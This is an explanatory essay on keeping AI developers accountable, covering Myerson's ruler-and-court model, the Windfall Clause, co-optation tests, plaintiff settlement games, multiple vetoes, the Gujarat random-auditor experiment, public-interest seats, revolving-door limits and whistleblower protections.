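In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year and expects a challenger about every five years. If he deals with the captains separately, he cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. With a court that can only desert him, he can recruit until his rivals have about 16. Rulers whose courts can remove them each recruit 30, so a ruler without such a court gets no support. The 30 captains together receive 75 of the 90, but a ruler who refuses to pay that much never wins power.

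Myerson does not discuss AI, but his model suggests which protections would still work if AI became more capable. The threat that captains will desert a ruler matters only while he expects to need their help again. If challengers are rare, even captains who talk to one another can make him keep only small promises. An AI project that no longer needs its partners' work is in a similar position. It would have reason to keep its promises to them only if they could still remove its leaders or have a court enforce what they are owed.

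### Cash, votes and a share of the windfall

Payment in advance avoids the question of trust. If the allied state in the earlier example receives 20 immediately, it loses nothing even if the project never pays again. A smaller advance also helps, because if the state receives 10 now and a promise of 50, it needs to think the 50 only 20 per cent likely to arrive. Myerson adds that an advance can act as a signal, since a ruler who pays each new captain before the battle shows that he has not hired more than he means to keep. The drawbacks are that young projects are often short of cash and that the recipient may take the money and object anyway. A recipient that does give up its power to block also has nothing left to bargain with when a new danger appears.

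Shareholders with votes resemble Myerson's court if they can learn how the company treats each of them and can together dismiss its leaders. But a company might dilute their votes by issuing new shares, and a government running its own project might change the law. Votes also have power only to the extent that people are willing to obey the result, as OpenAI's old directors discovered. Shares without votes, like most that employees hold, give a claim on future profits but no power to enforce it from inside the company.

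O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a promise to the public. An AI company would bind itself, before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. What it owes depends on its annual profit as a share of everything the world produces:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company donates |
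|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in all. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, they estimate an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million, after discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year. Their stated inputs give a figure closer to $1 billion. Even $1 billion is small compared with the possible donation, which helps them argue that American company law would let directors agree to it.

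The low cost also makes signing the clause weak evidence that a company sincerely wants to share, because a company that expects never to owe anything can sign just as easily. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the payments would make people who lose their jobs to AI less likely to support drastic political responses. The clause might therefore reduce opposition years before anyone receives money. The payments would address the concerns of people who object to AI because they fear losing their income, but not of those who fear that the AI is unsafe.

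Some critics would prefer a tax, whose revenue elected governments could spend. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but say that a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies and could send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, for use if taxes fail to capture a monopoly's profits.

The allied state would get little reassurance from the clause. Even if the company were certain to pay, a 10 per cent chance of a windfall from which the state expected to receive 50 in donations would be worth only 5, and the state stands to lose 20. Payment would also be far from certain. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might use accounting tricks or simply ignore its obligations. The company would owe the most when it earned more than a tenth of the world's output, and few governments would then be strong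 enough to make it pay.

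## What keeps those who can say no from being bought off or divided?

An allied state that gave up its veto over an AI project for a share of some future windfall would make a poor bargain, because it could not force the company to pay. Other offers deserve acceptance. Four questions help to tell an acceptable bargain from one that buys off a check on the project:

1. Is the offer public?
2. Do the people who bear the risk share in it?
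3. Does it answer the reasons for restraint?
4. Can those who accept it still refuse later?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wants a safety agency to approve a model that the agency thinks could help criminals attack the computers that control drinking water. Larkfield might make a "repair offer", in which it keeps the model's hacking functions switched off until the agency's own tests show they are safe, and pays for security repairs at water companies. Or it might make a "pipe offer", in which it releases the model unchanged and gives the towns at risk $200 million for new water pipes, and the agency promises not to reopen the case for five years. Larkfield would publish the terms of either offer.

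| Question | Repair offer | Pipe offer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it public? | Yes | Yes |
| Do those at risk share in it? | Yes, they get safer water systems | Yes, they get new pipes |
| Does it answer the objection? | Yes, and the agency checks the answer itself | No, the model helps criminals as much as before |
| Can the agency still refuse? | Yes, it can withdraw its approval | Not for five years |

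The pipe offer is open and generous, but it is still co-optation because it fails the last two questions. Secrecy and payments that bypass the people at risk are warning signs, but neither proves co-optation. For example, an honest agreement may have to keep a dangerous technical detail secret, and it can still pass if someone with no stake in it reads the whole text.

Giving up the power to refuse is sometimes reasonable. A town that gets a good sound barrier loses little by promising never to complain about a data centre's noise, because noise is easy to predict. But an AI model's dangers may appear only after its release, so an agency that permanently gives up its power to refuse takes a much larger risk. An agency that a developer has already won over may also be too quick to decide that its objection has been answered, so a court, a legislature or the press should check as well.

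### How a group can refuse together

A group can accept a bad deal even when each member judges her own offer correctly. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) studies people who sue the same defendant and share the fixed cost of a trial. *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* (Rutkowski and Stremitzer) illustrates the problem with two plaintiffs who would each win $3 in a trial that costs $4 whether one or both sue. Each would clear $1 if they sued together but lose $1 by suing alone. The defendant can therefore settle with one for slightly more than $1 and pay the other almost nothing.

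With more plaintiffs, the defendant makes a ladder of offers. Let D be the total damages, C the cost of the trial and N the number of plaintiffs. In Che and Spier's model, the offers to plaintiffs i = 1 to N are

max(0, D/N − C/i).

Suppose five plaintiffs would recover 100 in total at trial and split a cost of 60. The defendant can settle with all of them by offering one plaintiff 8, another 5 and the other three nothing. If all five went to trial, each would recover 20, pay 12 and keep 8, so the plaintiff offered 8 accepts. The other four would then pay 15 each and keep 5, so the one offered 5 accepts too. The last three would each pay 20 to recover 20, so they settle for nothing. The group gets 13 instead of the 40 it could have won. With the same total damages and trial cost, two plaintiffs would get 20 between them, and a very large group would get about 9. State regulators who share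 the cost of suing an AI developer could be in the same position.

Che and Spier show that any one of three arrangements would restore the full 40.

**The plaintiffs can require everyone's consent to settle.** They agree to accept all the offers or reject them all, and to accept only by unanimous vote. Whoever has the worst offer can then send the whole group to trial, where she would keep 8, so the defendant must offer everyone 8. Each member can block the settlement, just as any one of the five overseers could halt the project alone. But Che and Spier assume identical plaintiffs, and in a real group one stubborn or mistaken member could block a settlement that suits everyone else.

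Plaintiffs can agree to refuse any offer that doesn't treat them all equally. The defendant then cannot pay one plaintiff 8 in order to give three others nothing. An equal offer of 5 fails because all five do better at trial. They still need to trust each other, since a plaintiff who expects the other four to take 5 would take it too. This fits Landeo and Spier's experiment, in which talking to each other protected buyers only when the seller had to treat them equally.

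**Members of a group can sometimes compensate one another for refusing offers.** The three plaintiffs who were offered nothing could each give 1 to the one who was offered 8. She would end up with 11 by going to trial, and they would still keep 7 each. Agencies can rarely pay one another, but a well-funded one can cover more of the cost of a lawsuit or lend the others its technical staff. Allied governments could agree to compensate any member that loses trade because it refused an offer.

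The pact can fail if the defendant approaches people one at a time. In the two-person case, suppose the defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If she refuses, it can settle with the second for $1, leaving the first with a suit that costs more than it would win. She therefore settles for nothing, and so does the second plaintiff, who now has no case worth bringing. A typical equal-treatment rule does not prevent this, because it applies only to accepted offers. A better rule would also cover refused offers, or require everyone to answer at the same time.

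These arrangements also have drawbacks. Che and Spier find that when plaintiffs know their own losses but the defendant does not, a perfectly coordinated pair goes to trial more often than a divided one, and trials are expensive. In related work, Spier finds that equal-treatment clauses can, under some conditions, reduce what plaintiffs receive and increase litigation. *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* adds that members of the group can exploit each other, depending on how they structure the talks.

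### How many vetoes are enough?

If several bodies each hold a veto, a project must win over all of them, but any one of them can also block a safe project by mistake. Suppose each body wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe projects and wrongly approves 40 per cent of unsafe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Separate vetoes | Safe projects blocked | Unsafe projects approved |
|---|---|---|
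| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |

A second veto prevents many mistakes, but a fourth and fifth mostly block safe projects. In practice, each extra veto would help less than this, because overseers often rely on the same evaluator's report and would share its errors. A body with a veto may also use it to demand something unrelated, such as a factory in its chairman's district.

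Extra vetoes help only if the project needs permission to proceed, because otherwise they protect it by blocking new rules. A deadline can prevent deadlock, but if an agency's silence counts as approval, the project can win approval by keeping the agency from finishing its work. It is safer to require each body to give reasons for its decision by a fixed date and let a court review them.

An official whose only power is to ban a product may hesitate to use it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a ladder of sanctions that a regulator can climb if a firm fails to cooperate and descend if it improves. They argue that a severe penalty at the top makes the regulator's milder requests more effective, so the regulator seldom has to impose it. For an AI model, the steps might run from extra tests to a restricted release, a fine and finally a halt.

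### Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat

A veto doesn't protect people if it relies on false evidence. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat more honest. The state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants in 1996 to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid.

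An audit firm could not serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. Duflo and colleagues placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

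1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees to 52,500.

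Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the two. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole change.

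Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the fall came in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

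The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the drop in false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants strongly affect it. The fall shrinks to about 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The four changes took effect together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

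### Would this work for AI audits?

AI developers also choose their own evaluators, and under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditor. A public body could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, which is the part of the Gujarat system that would transfer best to AI. A developer could then no longer replace a harsh evaluator with a lenient one, and an evaluator could publish bad news without risking its future access. METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about losing access had influenced their report on OpenAI.

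The repeat readings would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for each. A second evaluator can repeat a test of how often a model answers dangerous questions, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether the model could deceive its developer, and no measurement would settle it. Bonuses for accuracy might push evaluators towards whatever is easiest to measure, so they would work best for repeatable tests, with a flat rate for judgements about risk.

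Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas few organisations in the world can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Those organisations specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to study a model's hacking skills. A lottery among the evaluators qualified in each subject would be safer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Evaluators embedded at an AI company need that time too, but one who stays for years may make friends there.

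The plants changed their behaviour because they feared a regulator that was willing to cut off their electricity. Nobody can impose a comparable penalty for a bad audit under the White House Accord. Honest audits would still inform the public, customers and courts, but the experiment gives no evidence that developers would make their models safer in response.

### A seat for the public

Even with honest evidence, a regulator may decide in the industry's favor. Rotating staff and limiting their discretion can reduce that danger, but *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) points out that both make it harder for regulators and firms to work together well. It proposes instead adding a public-interest group as a third party, which would see all the information the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with firms, and have the same right to sue them. If OpenAI's critics had had these rights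 during its restructuring, they could have sued on their own instead of depending on two attorneys general.

Ayres and Braithwaite think some influence by firms can benefit everyone, for example when it stops a regulator from punishing a trivial breach while the firm repairs a serious hazard. They want the group to accept such concessions but object when the regulator ignores real evasion.

A developer could also try to win over the group, whose leaders may come to value their seat, their access or a future job at the company. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that other groups should be able to compete for the seat. They describe an Australian consumer federation that could afford to join only about 50 standards committees at a time and asked to see the drafts and minutes of some others. The standards body kept the federation informed because it expected political trouble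 if the federation found out later. Voters could also influence who gets a seat, either through party platforms or vouchers that direct public money to the groups they trust.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical", and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that such collaboration needs at least a local issue, groups willing to cooperate, and a process that lets mainstream groups exclude fringe ones. AI regulation meets few of these conditions. Groups that care about children, jobs or catastrophic accidents want different rules, and a developer could satisfy one group at the expense of the others.

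A government can also appoint an advocate for the public. *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* describes offices of this kind, which became prominent in American hearings on utility prices in the 1970s and 1980s. An AI safety advocate appointed this way would not need donors but would depend on the government, which is a serious weakness if that government is trying to build the AI.

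### Disclosure, job moves and money

Wei and colleagues match remedies to the ways companies influence AI policy. Disclosure appears most often, as a remedy for lobbying, gifts, public relations and pressure on the media. Most of their experts doubted it would be enough. One thought making lobbyists report their meetings would help only slightly, but another praised existing federal disclosure laws as effective and strictly enforced.

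Disclosure works only if someone can act on what it reveals. A voter who learns that a senator met a developer twelve times still does not know what they agreed. Disclosure also comes too late if the important choices happen before a bill exists, when the framing of the problem largely determines the first draft. Wei and colleagues therefore want people from outside the industry to take part at that stage, although they admit that consulting more people slows policymaking.

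To address the revolving door, Wei and colleagues suggest stronger limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. One expert said that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices know less about the companies and the roles in them. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year, but it lets them work for companies the department regulates during that time. A lobbying ban makes former officials less valuable to companies, so it should also reduce the temptation to please those companies while in office. It would have less effect on patent examiners like those Tabakovic and Wollmann studied, whom firms may hire for their technical skill. A strict ban would also discourage experts from entering government. Higher pay and better careers for regulators avoid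 that problem, though no government can match what leading AI companies pay.

Independent funding protects academics and auditors from having to please a company. Academics also need computing power and data, which governments could provide through public AI infrastructure. But a minister may cut the budget of a publicly funded evaluator who criticises the government's AI programme. A minister would find it harder to make this threat if the money came from a fund with several sources and a budget fixed for some years.

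Wei and colleagues propose few remedies for some forms of influence. Many of the experts they consulted thought it largely impossible to target cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook. They also list no remedy for companies that delay rules through repeated lawsuits and requests for reconsideration, and say scholars need to study the problem further.

### Protecting employees who report danger

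An employee may know of a danger that no evaluator has found, and her employer can easily punish her for reporting it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has the power to address the problem. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company.

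These protections cover only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model may be legal. The Act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who confides in an embedded evaluator may have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

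The European Union's AI Act relies on a broader law, the 2019 whistleblower directive, to protect people who report that a company has broken the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

None of these laws can protect the value of an employee's shares, which may fall if her report delays a model. A government could offset such losses with rewards, like those American regulators pay for reports of securities fraud, but rewards may also attract weak or exaggerated claims. In a secret state programme, the authority that receives reports might also be running the project, so staff would need to be able to report to a legislature or court as well.

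### Safeguards that one leader cannot remove

A company can cancel a voluntary safety council, and a president can withdraw his own executive order. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but says that removing some, such as government oversight, requires more than one person's consent. It recommends that developers share information with others about their models' abilities and how computing power is used, that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

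Sharing a dangerous model also adds risk, because each additional party with access might misuse it or let someone steal it. Sharing information about the model's abilities is safer, and is often enough for a regulator deciding whether to object. Forethought argues that even powerful people have good reason to support such safeguards while they do not yet know which of them will gain an advantage from AI.
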